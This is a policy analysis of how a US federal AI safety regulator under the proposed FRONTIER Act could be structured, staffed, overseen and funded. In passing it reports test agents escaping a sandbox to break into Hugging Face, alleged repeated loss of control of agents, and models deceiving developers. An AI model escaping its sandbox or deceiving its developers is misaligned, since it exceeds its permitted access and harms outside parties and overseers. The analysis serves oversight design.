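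By 2020 a majority of the justices had grown skeptical of laws that limit the president's power to fire agency heads. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, they struck down such a limit for the bureau's single director, who held a great deal of executive power and answered to nobody. They left *Humphrey's Executor* standing for some commissions with several members. If Congress had created an AI regulator in 2023, it could not have protected a single administrator from being fired at will, but it could have tried to protect the members of a commission.

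That option closed on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The Court ruled against her six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). As DLA Piper (2026) summarizes the majority's reasoning, Article II of the Constitution gives the president the executive power and the responsibility to faithfully execute the laws, so officers who use that power must work under the president's supervision, which includes the power to remove them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that only then are they "accountable to the President, and the President to the people".

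When the Supreme Court temporarily allowed Slaughter's firing to stand in 2025, Justice Elena Kagan warned that a president could now "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. For AI this is a practical worry as well as a constitutional one, because the agency would mainly regulate a handful of very rich companies, each of which can lobby the president directly.

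Congress probably could not write an AI agency into one of the remaining exceptions. Roberts acknowledged that some offices don't come with executive power, but his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On the same day, the Court ruled in a separate, narrow decision that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve official a proper chance to contest her dismissal, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. An agency that writes binding safety rules, licenses auditors and pursues violators is nothing like a central bank and would almost certainly count as executive.

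The opinion leaves a little more room for bodies that work for Congress. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as accepting that Congress can have independent agencies that "assist it with its functions". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, is the obvious model. Congress could set up an AI observatory there to study incidents and report on whether the regulator is doing its job. It could not let the observatory punish anyone, because the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws.

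Congress can still create a five-member AI commission, require expertise and Senate confirmation, and make the members vote in public, but the president could fire any of them at any time. A party-balance rule does little if the president can dismiss the other party's members, as Trump did at the FTC, and leave their seats empty.

Even without protection from removal, a commission has some advantages. A member who disagrees can publish a dissent, and five people may catch an error that one would miss. But a commission cannot act without a quorum, a minimum number of members in office. Trump fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, and the board could not decide cases for most of that year. An AI regulator in the same position might be unable to issue a rule or order during an emergency. A single administrator now looks like the better choice, because the duties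 can pass to an acting official.

Some independence can come from people the president cannot fire. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sign up to receive developers' reports and sue over violations, so some cases could go ahead even if the administration did not act. The GAO would report each year on the market for IVOs and their independence from the AI industry. The IVOs are private and would see developers' unredacted records. But they would depend on the under secretary for their licenses, and the bill's independence rules cover industry money, not pressure from the White House.

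### Does the Senate have to confirm the head?

The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to nominate officers of the United States and the Senate to confirm them, but Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers. The clause doesn't cover ordinary government employees.

The under secretary in the July FRONTIER Act would clearly be an officer. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) and *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) that an officer is someone who holds a continuing position and exercises significant authority under federal law. Writing rules that bind OpenAI and Google is significant authority. The Commerce secretary may therefore make the appointment only if the under secretary is an inferior officer.

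In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Court described inferior officers as people whose work a Senate-confirmed superior directs and supervises. It applied this test strictly in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021). The Commerce secretary had appointed the judges who decide patent disputes, and no superior in the executive branch could review their decisions. The Court held that this was too much unreviewable power for inferior officers, so it let the Senate-confirmed director of the Patent and Trademark Office review the decisions.

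A 2025 case, *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, is more helpful to the FRONTIER Act. It concerned a task force of outside experts who decide which preventive health services insurers must cover for free. The Court held that the experts were inferior officers because the health secretary could fire them at will and block their recommendations before they took effect.

The AI under secretary falls somewhere between the patent judges and the health experts. The Commerce secretary could presumably fire the under secretary at will, since the power to appoint normally includes the power to remove and the bill's definition of the office doesn't limit removal. But the rulemaking section gives its powers specifically to the under secretary and doesn't provide for review by the secretary. A company that disliked a rule could use *Arthrex* to argue that the under secretary who wrote it was not lawfully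 appointed. A court would probably find enough supervision in the secretary's general authority over the department. Still, relying on that would needlessly risk the whole rulebook, since one sentence letting the secretary review the under secretary's decisions would settle the matter.

The added sentence would make the office less independent. Without a Senate vote, the appointment is lawful only because the Commerce secretary controls whoever holds the job. If Congress wants an AI safety official whom the secretary cannot overrule, the Senate has to confirm that official.

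The Senate already confirms the department's other under secretaries, and it should probably confirm this one too. Senators can question a nominee under oath about ties to developers and ask for promises, such as to publish test results. From January 2027 the Democratic majority could reject a nominee who seemed too close to the White House or to a company. But a contested confirmation could easily use up the 180 days that the July bill allows for the first rules, although federal law usually lets an acting official fill a vacancy for a limited time.

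Senate confirmation would not guarantee that a good official stays in the job. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The president could also remove a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary, but that would be politically harder because the White House would have to send a replacement to the same senators and explain what happened.

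### Promotion, safety and the Atomic Energy Commission

The usual objection to putting the agency in the Commerce Department is that the department's purpose is to help business. By statute it must "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce. Since 2025 it has also run a program to sell American AI abroad, and CAISI's duties include opposing burdensome foreign regulation. An official who wanted to announce that a leading American model had failed a safety audit could face pressure from colleagues trying to export it.

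The standard historical example is the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954 Congress gave it the job of both developing a civilian nuclear industry and making sure the reactors were safe. The commission paid for reactor research, encouraged utilities to build reactors, and then decided whether to license them. In 1972 it held long hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to flood an overheating reactor core with water. Several of the government's own reactor researchers testified that they doubted the systems would work as the commission assumed, and critics accused the commission of suppressing such doubts.

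Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and a separate agency, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over research and promotion. Congress made the change partly because of safety concerns and partly because the oil crisis had made policymakers want a single agency for energy research.

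The breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission is mixed evidence that promotion and safety don't belong together, though it is often cited as proof. The old commission's conduct fits the theory fairly well. But after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude survived in the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The split had removed the legal duty to promote nuclear power without changing how people worked, which is hardly surprising, since the new agency inherited its staff, its rules and dozens of licensed reactors from the old one.

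No one can know how the Atomic Energy Commission would have behaved if Congress had left it intact. It might have become stricter after the hearings, or Three Mile Island might have been worse. One case with no comparison can show that separation didn't solve the problem within four years, but not that it was useless.

Kemeny's inquiry also recommended replacing the five nuclear commissioners with a single administrator, confirmed by the Senate and removable by the president, because it thought the commission was badly managed and responsibility was too diffuse. That recommendation looks rather modern after *Slaughter*. President Carter kept the commission but strengthened its chairman. The inquiry thought clear responsibility mattered more for safety than protection from the president, though its members were not considering a president on close terms with the heads of the companies.

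The Interior Department once enforced mine safety while also promoting mineral production. In 1977 Congress moved enforcement to the Labor Department, whose purpose is to protect workers, and put an assistant secretary in charge. This separated safety from promotion without creating a new independent agency. Trahan's revision would put an official of the same rank in charge of AI oversight, but would leave it in the department that promotes AI.

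It's harder to find a department that suits AI enforcement as well as the Labor Department suits workplace safety. Homeland Security has cyber experts but little experience with AI developers, and the Energy Department has its own partnerships with the companies, which could conflict with enforcing rules against them. A stand-alone agency would have the clearest mission, but it would need its own lawyers, payroll, secure buildings and classified networks before it could do much, and getting them could take years.

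Commerce can start sooner because it already has CAISI's testing agreements and some of the government's few specialists in frontier models. It also has experience with this kind of internal conflict, since one of its bureaus promotes exports while another restricts them, each under its own Senate-confirmed under secretary. The export controls it placed on Anthropic's models in June show that it will act against a major American company, though not yet under published standards.

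Events at CAISI since then are a better guide to the risk. Two former government officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the White House recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The center has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Nobody has shown that the White House altered or suppressed a result. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. But outsiders cannot tell who made a decision under an informal arrangement, and moving the center to another department would not prevent a similar request there.

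The agency should probably start in the Commerce Department, with rules that make interference visible. A statute could let its Senate-confirmed head publish test results, except for classified material and trade secrets, without the secretary's approval. The secretary could still overrule the head's decisions, but only in writing and with reasons sent to Congress. The export and trade officials could take over CAISI's job of opposing foreign regulation. If this arrangement failed, Congress could move the agency, as it did with mine safety.

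## What would the technical staff do, and how many would be needed?

The number of people an AI safety agency needs depends mostly on how it learns of violations. It could send its own staff into the laboratories, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. It could license private auditors and check their work, which is the FRONTIER Act's main method. Or it could wait for developers and their employees to report problems. An agency can mix these methods, but each requires different staff and misses different violations.

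Comparable bodies differ enormously in size.

| Body | Staff | As of | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Probably fewer than 70 | July 2026 | Voluntary testing |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | 2025 | Voluntary testing and research |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 | 2025 | Enforcing EU rules on general-purpose models, plus policy and research funding |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 | 2025 | Licensing and inspecting reactors and other nuclear sites |

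The figure for CAISI is an inference. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, put the British institute's staff at more than three times CAISI's. If the British institute employs about 200 people, including managers and support staff, CAISI has fewer than 67.

The funding gap is wider. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop, a news site about government technology. ABC News reported an estimate that this is about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer puts it closer to one-sixth because it also counts half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years.

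The extra British money seems to have helped testers find more vulnerabilities. Transformer reported that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that British testers found and none from CAISI. The comparison may be a little unfair, since developers choose what goes into those documents and the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments in June.

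The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has about 30 employees for each of the country's 94 operating reactors, though many of those employees work on fuel, waste and medical materials instead. That ratio doesn't apply to AI, where one company may train dozens of models, but how the commission inspects plants is still worth examining.

### Resident inspectors and government testers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. They have an office on the site and can go almost anywhere without notice. On an ordinary day they read the control room's logs, sit in on the plant's meetings, and pick a few jobs to watch, such as the test of a backup pump. Specialists visit from a regional office to check areas such as fire protection. When inspectors find a problem, the commission rates how much it could have raised the risk of an accident,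 and a worse rating brings more inspections. Residents must normally leave a plant after seven years, so they don't get too close to the people they inspect.

A resident inspector at an AI laboratory would need an account on the company's systems and enough skill to search them, because the useful evidence is in training records, sandbox settings and transcripts of what the agents did. In July, a resident inspector at OpenAI could have asked why the company had switched off its models' hacking filters and what would happen if the sandbox's one outside link failed. The inspector probably would not have found the flaw in that link, but the government would have heard about the break-in from its own inspector rather than from OpenAI.

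Testing the models is a different job, and NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six teams that already do a version of it. Two run the cyber, chemical and biological evaluations, and a third manages the agreements with developers. The agent security team attacks AI agents to see whether an outsider could hijack them. The frontier assessment team works with developers on evaluations before release, and the applied systems team studies how people use AI in real settings. As of September 30, 2026, none of the six was hiring.

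A typical evaluation starts when the developer gives the testers access to a model, ideally including a version without its usual safeguards. The testers run it through a large set of tasks many times, because models don't behave the same way each time. Specialists then read the results to decide whether, for example, a plausible answer about a pathogen would work in practice. The testers send their findings to the developer and may repeat the tests after it has made changes. The methods are still developing, and NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027, on draft practices for measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model improves what a person can do.

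Even good testers see a model only at certain moments, and the developer may change it the following week. A high score on a hacking test doesn't show whether the company's engineers respond to alarms at night. Resident inspectors can fill some of that gap, but they too check only a sample of the work. Stationing government staff with access to sensitive systems at every leading laboratory would also give foreign spies a few more people to target.

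This is the most expensive way for the government to learn of violations. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing facilities. It estimates that this would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Representative Obernolte's bill to make CAISI permanent would provide $20 million a year, although FedScoop reported that he has said the real need is closer to $100 million. According to Transformer, a House spending rule kept his committee from going higher.

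The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that government officials get infrequent and rather general briefings on frontier AI because too few experts are available to prepare them. A testing staff could help prepare these briefings even if it never found a violation.

### Licensed auditors

The FRONTIER Act would leave most inspections to licensed private auditors called IVOs. Only "very large" developers would have to hire one. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. About five companies meet both thresholds.

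An organization that wants a license must send the under secretary a plan. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the plan must describe the auditor's tests and methods, how it will keep them current, how it will check that a developer has fixed a problem, and its staff's qualifications. The under secretary may grant the license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

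The developer then hires a licensed auditor and must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The auditor must cover the developer's internal use of its models as well as its public releases. At least every six months, the auditor sends an assessment report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to soften a finding before the government reads it.

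The developer has 14 days to tell the auditor in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections. The auditor has another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the under secretary a summary of the findings together with that opinion.

Some reports and assessments fall outside the six-month cycle. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the auditor must file a supplemental report within seven days. The auditor must also refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce secretary. The under secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, for example to repeat a test or to see what changed after an incident. That may be the most valuable power in the system for a small office, because someone else's staff will do the work.

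Auditors must judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a strange standard for auditors to apply because it requires a political and moral judgment. An engineer can test whether a sandbox leaks, but two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether faster drug discovery is worth a one in ten thousand chance of a catastrophe. The definition also lets a very useful model carry more risk than a mediocre one. Congress might prefer that, but it should say so openly and not leave the tradeoff to a contractor.

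The bill requires the developer to respond to the recommendations but doesn't plainly say that it must carry them out, so it is also unclear what happens if the developer disagrees. The under secretary's licensing rules are supposed to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". Those rules might settle this, or they might apply only to the auditors.

The system would start slowly. The under secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers then have a year from the first license to hire an auditor. If everyone used all the time available, no auditor would have to start work until about 18 months after enactment, and the first report could come six months after that. At the current pace of development, several generations of models would be released in that time.

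Supporters see private auditors as a way to get expertise quickly. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment describes outside evaluation as a good way to build capacity beyond "exec branch scrambles" and to learn how the companies use models internally. Private auditors can also begin without waiting for Congress to fund a large government staff. But using them reduces the agency's payroll without increasing the number of experts.

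### Who picks and pays the auditor?

If a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, a strict auditor may lose the contract. Under the July text, the developer does both. The text has stricter rules for a separate yearly audit, which checks whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. For that audit, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. The bill doesn't repeat those restrictions for IVOs, but it requires the under secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules, which could include them. A ban on paying for good results would still let a developer choose the most lenient auditor.

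An experiment in India suggests that auditors report more accurately when the companies they inspect don't choose or pay them and when someone checks their work. Industrial plants in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this system for a random group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

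The experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. A second technician can measure the same smokestack, while a second evaluation of a frontier model could take weeks and still leave room for honest disagreement. But the auditors in Gujarat misreported simple numbers that other people could check, so auditors with the same incentives would be unlikely to do better on vaguer questions.

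Congress could adapt the arrangement fairly easily. Developers would pay a fee into a fund, and the agency would draw each developer's auditor at random from those with suitable skills and no conflicts. An auditor might keep the assignment for three years, because learning how a laboratory works takes months and frequent changes would waste that effort. Developers would probably object that they should choose who sees their most valuable secrets. They could have the right to reject an auditor for a documented security problem, but not because another client found the auditor tough. A random draw would also prevent a political appointee from sending the harshest auditor to a company the president dislikes.

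The Senate-confirmed official in Trahan's November revision might find it easier to refuse a license to a well-connected applicant, but Senate confirmation would not change an auditor's incentive to keep its client.

The bill weakens another source of pressure by giving licensed auditors immunity from most lawsuits. If a model causes a catastrophe, nobody can sue its auditor for the loss unless the auditor's willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victim must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require. A company that lost $2 billion in property because an auditor was careless would have no claim against the auditor.

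There is a reasonable case for giving auditors some protection from lawsuits, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt any of them and few insurers would cover the risk. Without immunity, there might be no auditors. But Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill in Trahan's collection because it would create verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", and auditors are not very accountable if almost nobody can sue them. A cap on damages would keep them solvent and still give them a reason to be careful.

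The remaining threat to an auditor is losing its license, which the under secretary must revoke if models the auditor verified fail to reach the acceptable level, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer failed to make the recommended corrections. This gives auditors a strong reason to warn developers, perhaps about everything, which would bury the important findings. Revocation may also be hard to use. If only three or four organizations have licenses, revoking one could leave a developer without an auditor and the government without reports. Financial regulators have had the same worry since 2002, when the collapse of Arthur Andersen left only four accounting firms able to audit most of the largest companies.

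### Reports from developers and whistleblowers

A small agency could rely mainly on what people tell it. The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The term covers stolen or altered model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. Every three months, large developers would send the under secretary a summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

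These rules would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because loss of control doesn't require injury and the bill's exception for tests applies only to deceptive models. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI might have argued that its agents were still pursuing the task it gave them, though in an unwelcome way. The 72-hour deadline would also have done little to speed up the first report, because it starts only when the developer knows enough, and OpenAI was slow to trace the intrusion to its own test.

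Hugging Face could also have filed a report, because the bill lets members of the public use the same confidential channel as developers. The under secretary must review every report from a developer but only "may" review those from the public. That discretion is sensible for handling thousands of minor complaints, but it also means that a warning from the victim of an attack could go unread while the responsible company was still working out what had happened.

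The agency would have trouble following up on incident reports. Unless the under secretary requires more by rule, a developer's report needs little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The bill doesn't give the under secretary a general power to subpoena records or enter a laboratory. For the five or so largest companies, the under secretary can order an extra assessment from the auditor. Smaller frontier developers have no such auditor, so the staff would have to rely on them to answer questions voluntarily.

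Reports also can't reveal what a company has failed to notice or decided to hide, so information from employees matters. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have protected whistleblowers across the AI industry, with rights they could not sign away in an employment contract. The FRONTIER Act dropped these protections. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* covers all nine sections of the bill without mentioning whistleblowers. An engineer could use the confidential channel to report a concealed incident, but the bill would offer no remedy if the company found out and fired the engineer.

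California's law might still help some of them, since the bill's preemption clause covers transparency, auditing and incident reporting but doesn't mention retaliation. It would be much safer for Congress to restore the June protections. Companies may reasonably worry that employees will expose trade secrets, but the bill already limits access to reports to officials who need them. Protecting whistleblowers would also require very little of the agency beyond reading what they send.

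### An illustrative staffing estimate

The estimate below is an illustration, not a forecast. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules and two reporting channels, and the estimate covers the staff needed for each, based on five very large developers. It excludes smaller developers, which would add work.

| Duty due within 180 days | Staff for the first 180 days | Staff in later years | Work in later years |
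|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on developers' safety frameworks | 6 | 3 | Yearly review and updates |
| Rules on licensing and overseeing auditors | 6 | 14 | Supervising auditors and checking their reports |
| Criteria for significant changes to models and frameworks | 4 | 1 | Deciding unclear cases |
| Channel for incident reports | 5 | 13 | Reading reports, following up, and staffing a desk at all hours |
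| Channel for catastrophic risk reports | 3 | 1 | Reading quarterly summaries |
| Shared work | 8 | 16 | Secure computer systems, legal advice, management, registration and disputes over redactions |
| **Illustrative total** | **32** | **48** | |

The numbers for the first 180 days are judgments about how many people it would take to draft a technical rule or build a secure reporting system. The later numbers for updating rules, deciding unclear cases and shared work are also judgments. Shared work would take 16 people: five for computer systems, four lawyers, five managers and administrators, and two for registration and redactions.

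The other figures are simple arithmetic, based on each employee working 44 weeks a year after leave and training. There are four licensed auditors, each supervised by two officials. The auditors file ten regular reports a year, the legal minimum for five developers, plus ten extra or supplemental ones. Three people spend four weeks checking each report, for a total of 240 weeks, or about six employees. The 20 quarterly summaries take two weeks each and require one employee.

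The estimate assumes that each developer reports 80 incidents a year. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents that many times during testing, and the estimate treats this as a typical year. It also assumes that each report takes two days to read and that one in ten needs another four weeks of work, slightly longer than outside investigators spent at OpenAI after the break-in. The reports from all developers would take 320 weeks of work a year, or eight employees. Keeping a desk open day and night would take another five.

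Staffing the first 180 days would be harder than it looks from the total of 32, because all 32 people would have to start on the day the bill became law. Borrowing them from CAISI would take about half or more of its staff and stop much of the testing it does now.

The number of technical staff depends heavily on the agency's main source of information. An agency that relied on reports and did not license auditors would need 34 people. Doing its own inspections and testing would raise that to about 87. The additional 53 would be two resident inspectors at each developer, ten engineers to run the testing computers, and 33 people to test six models a year from each developer. Three people would spend four weeks testing each model on each of four subjects. If the agency also licensed auditors, it would need 101 people, roughly the number of technical staff at the UK institute in 2025.

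At an assumed $300,000 per person for pay, benefits and overhead, the agency would spend about $10 million a year if it relied on reports, $14 million if it used licensed auditors, and $26 million if it did its own inspections and testing. These figures exclude computing and secure buildings, which the Federation of American Scientists' much higher estimate includes, and what developers would pay their auditors. The auditors would need many of the same specialists as the agency.

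The number of incidents is the least certain assumption. If each developer reported 400 a year instead of 80, an agency that used licensed auditors would need 77 people instead of 48. Companies running thousands of agents might well report 400 if every small escape from a sandbox counted as a loss of control. If Congress wants a small agency, it has to define "loss of control" before it sets the budget.

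## Could the government hire and keep them?

An agency of about 50 people is small by federal standards, but many of them would have to turn down much better-paid work. Most federal professionals work under the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades. Pay varies by city, but the maximum salary in 2026 is $197,200, which experienced staff in the top grade reach in both Washington and San Francisco.

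In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic advertised many research jobs with base salaries between about $300,000 and $500,000. Employees also receive shares, which are often worth more than the salary. At the end of the year, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, though a few very large awards probably inflate that average. A researcher who left a $400,000 salary for the federal maximum would lose half of that salary and any shares the company had promised but not yet handed over.

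Congress will not close the pay gap with the AI laboratories, and it probably doesn't need to, because the agency needs only a few dozen people. Some professors would take the job, as would some engineers who have already made their money and some younger ones who want to see inside several laboratories instead of one. But they have bills to pay and other offers, so the agency has to pay reasonably well and hire quickly.

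### Ways around the ordinary pay scale

Direct-hire authority makes hiring faster but doesn't raise pay. Agencies normally have to rate applicants against each other and give preference to veterans. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel office, can let agencies skip those steps when candidates are scarce or the need is urgent, and in late 2023 it did so for AI jobs across the government. The average federal hire took about 100 days in fiscal 2023, more than half of the 180 days in which the FRONTIER Act calls for the first rules. A top-secret clearance can take more than six months.

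Congress or the personnel office can also put jobs in the "excepted service", outside the competitive system that covers most federal posts. This lets a manager choose a strong candidate with much less procedure. Most of these jobs pay on the General Schedule unless a statute says otherwise. For example, the Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft from June, would let the Labor Department appoint up to 20 AI experts this way and pay them at the top grade, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Excepted jobs tend to be less secure, because most people in them must serve two years before they can appeal a dismissal.

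Financial regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, have their own pay scales. In 2001 GAO reported that about a third of the SEC's staff had left between 1998 and 2000. Its lawyers, accountants and examiners were leaving at more than twice the rate of people in similar federal jobs. Congress responded in 2002 by letting the SEC set its own pay scale to match those of the banking regulators, and departures fell. The raise wasn't the only reason, since the collapse of technology stocks had also made outside jobs scarcer. Higher pay didn't prevent the SEC from losing about 15% of its staff within months in 2025, many of them through buyouts that the administration offered.

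The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one of the most generous hiring arrangements on paper. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, it can hire scientific and technical staff for its work on medical products outside the competitive hiring system and pay them up to the president's salary of $400,000. Yet GAO reported in 2024 that vacancies among the FDA's drug inspectors had risen from 9% in November 2021 to 16% in June 2024. Pay was one complaint, but inspectors also left because of heavy workloads and constant travel. An AI agency with resident inspectors could face similar problems, although its inspectors would spend most of their time in one city.

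The Department of Homeland Security built a separate hiring and pay system for cybersecurity staff. It drops the General Schedule's grades, tests applicants on practical skills, and sets pay partly by what those skills earn in the market. Pay normally stops at the vice president's salary but can go higher in some expensive cities. Congress authorized the system in 2014, and the department took its first applications in November 2021. An AI agency that had to design its own pay system could easily lose several years too, so it would do better to copy an existing one.

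Bonuses are quicker to set up but easy to misuse. The department's inspector general reported in 2025 that its cybersecurity agency had spent about $138 million on bonuses meant to keep cyber specialists, and that about 240 recipients had jobs with no direct connection to cybersecurity.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 already lets universities lend people to the government. A professor can spend up to two years at an agency, and sometimes four, while staying on the university's payroll. The agency repays some or all of the salary, which can exceed the federal pay ceiling. The National Science Foundation relies heavily on these exchanges. Its inspector general calculated in 2013 that 184 borrowed academics had cost about $6.7 million more in a year than federal employees would have.

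These exchanges are probably the fastest way for an AI agency to get a few excellent testers. But they are open to universities, state governments and some nonprofits, not to companies, so the agency could not borrow an engineer from Google. Borrowed staff also go home, usually just as they have learned how the laboratories work. Under the June draft, before a temporary fellow from outside the government did AI work for an agency, both the fellow and the agency's head would have to certify that the fellow would not perform "inherently governmental functions". If that rule covers borrowed professors, they could test a model but probably could not decide whether its developer had broken the law.

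### What the bills would allow

The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would let the Commerce secretary appoint scientific, engineering and professional staff to CAISI without regard to the usual laws on appointments, staff numbers and pay. Their pay could not exceed the vice president's official salary, about $292,000 in 2026. The draft would also remove the 15-person limit on NIST's existing special authority to hire technical experts.

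Representative Obernolte's narrower bill to make CAISI permanent has the same pay ceiling but keeps the limit of 15, according to the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). Roll Call reported that at the committee's June meeting, Obernolte offered amendments to remove the limit and raise the bill's budget, then withdrew both and conceded that nobody yet knew the right numbers.

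The July FRONTIER Act contains no budget or hiring authority, though it would create a regulator with far more to do than Obernolte's CAISI. The committee's text expressly withholds regulatory power from CAISI.

| | June draft | House Science text | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money authorized | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | None |
| Experts outside the ordinary pay scale | No limit on number | 15 | No provision |
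| Ceiling on their basic pay | About $292,000 | About $292,000 | Not applicable |
| Fees | From auditors and large developers, for all of the center's costs | None | From large developers, for registration only |
| Expiry | 3 years after enactment | 5 years after enactment | None |

Congress could still fund the FRONTIER Act's office. An authorization only permits or recommends spending. The money comes from appropriations, which Congress often gives to programs that lack a current authorization. The under secretary could also use existing hiring routes, including direct-hire authority. But NIST's special posts belong to NIST, and the July bill puts its new official outside it. Without help from the Commerce Department's other offices, the under secretary would have to compete for people on the ordinary pay scale.

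Trahan's November revision would create an Office of AI Security, giving appropriators a specific body to fund. But the office couldn't make competitive job offers unless Congress also gave it money and some freedom to set pay.

That freedom would be fairly cheap. At an average of $300,000 each, 48 people would cost $14.4 million a year. If 20 of them earned the vice president's salary and cost about $420,000 each, the total would rise to $16.8 million. The extra $2.4 million is small compared with the $100 million in the June draft, or with the damage that one bad decision about a frontier model could do. A limit of 15 experts saves very little money and could leave the agency short of the people it most needs.

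One flaw in the June draft is that the section creating CAISI, including its fees and new pay authority, would lapse after three years. A researcher who left OpenAI to join the office might see it close before finishing a second major project. Congress often sets such deadlines to force itself to review a program, which is sensible for a preemption clause that people distrust. For hiring and retention, it would be better to require the review but let the office continue unless Congress votes to close it.

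### CAISI's departures and the British institute

CAISI has lost leaders and staff for reasons that higher salaries would not have fixed. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. That month, news outlets reported that the administration planned to dismiss up to about 500 probationary NIST employees. The institute looked especially exposed because it was new and nearly all its staff were recent hires. NIST then dismissed far fewer people, roughly 70, but a threat like that leads people to consider other jobs.

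In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the center. Burns lasted less than a week. Officials pushed Burns out over the connection to Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the administration, according to Washington Post sources cited by Сизов (2026) in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, an article for a Ukrainian technology site. Burns had the technical experience an AI regulator would badly want, and most such experience comes from working at a frontier laboratory, as Burns's did.

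Chris Fall took over later that month. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, and so knew how to manage a government research program. The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on July 20, about three months after the appointment, but gave no reason, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director of CAISI while continuing to run the rest of NIST. By then the center had also lost Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher who had joined in 2024 as its head of AI safety.

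The center now publishes so little that it is hard to say how much these changes hurt its testing. They can't have helped recruitment. A senior engineer who takes a large pay cut usually wants influence in exchange, and CAISI seemed to be losing influence too. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate the repair of software flaws. Сизов noted that the announcement named other agencies but not CAISI, although cybersecurity is one of the center's main subjects.

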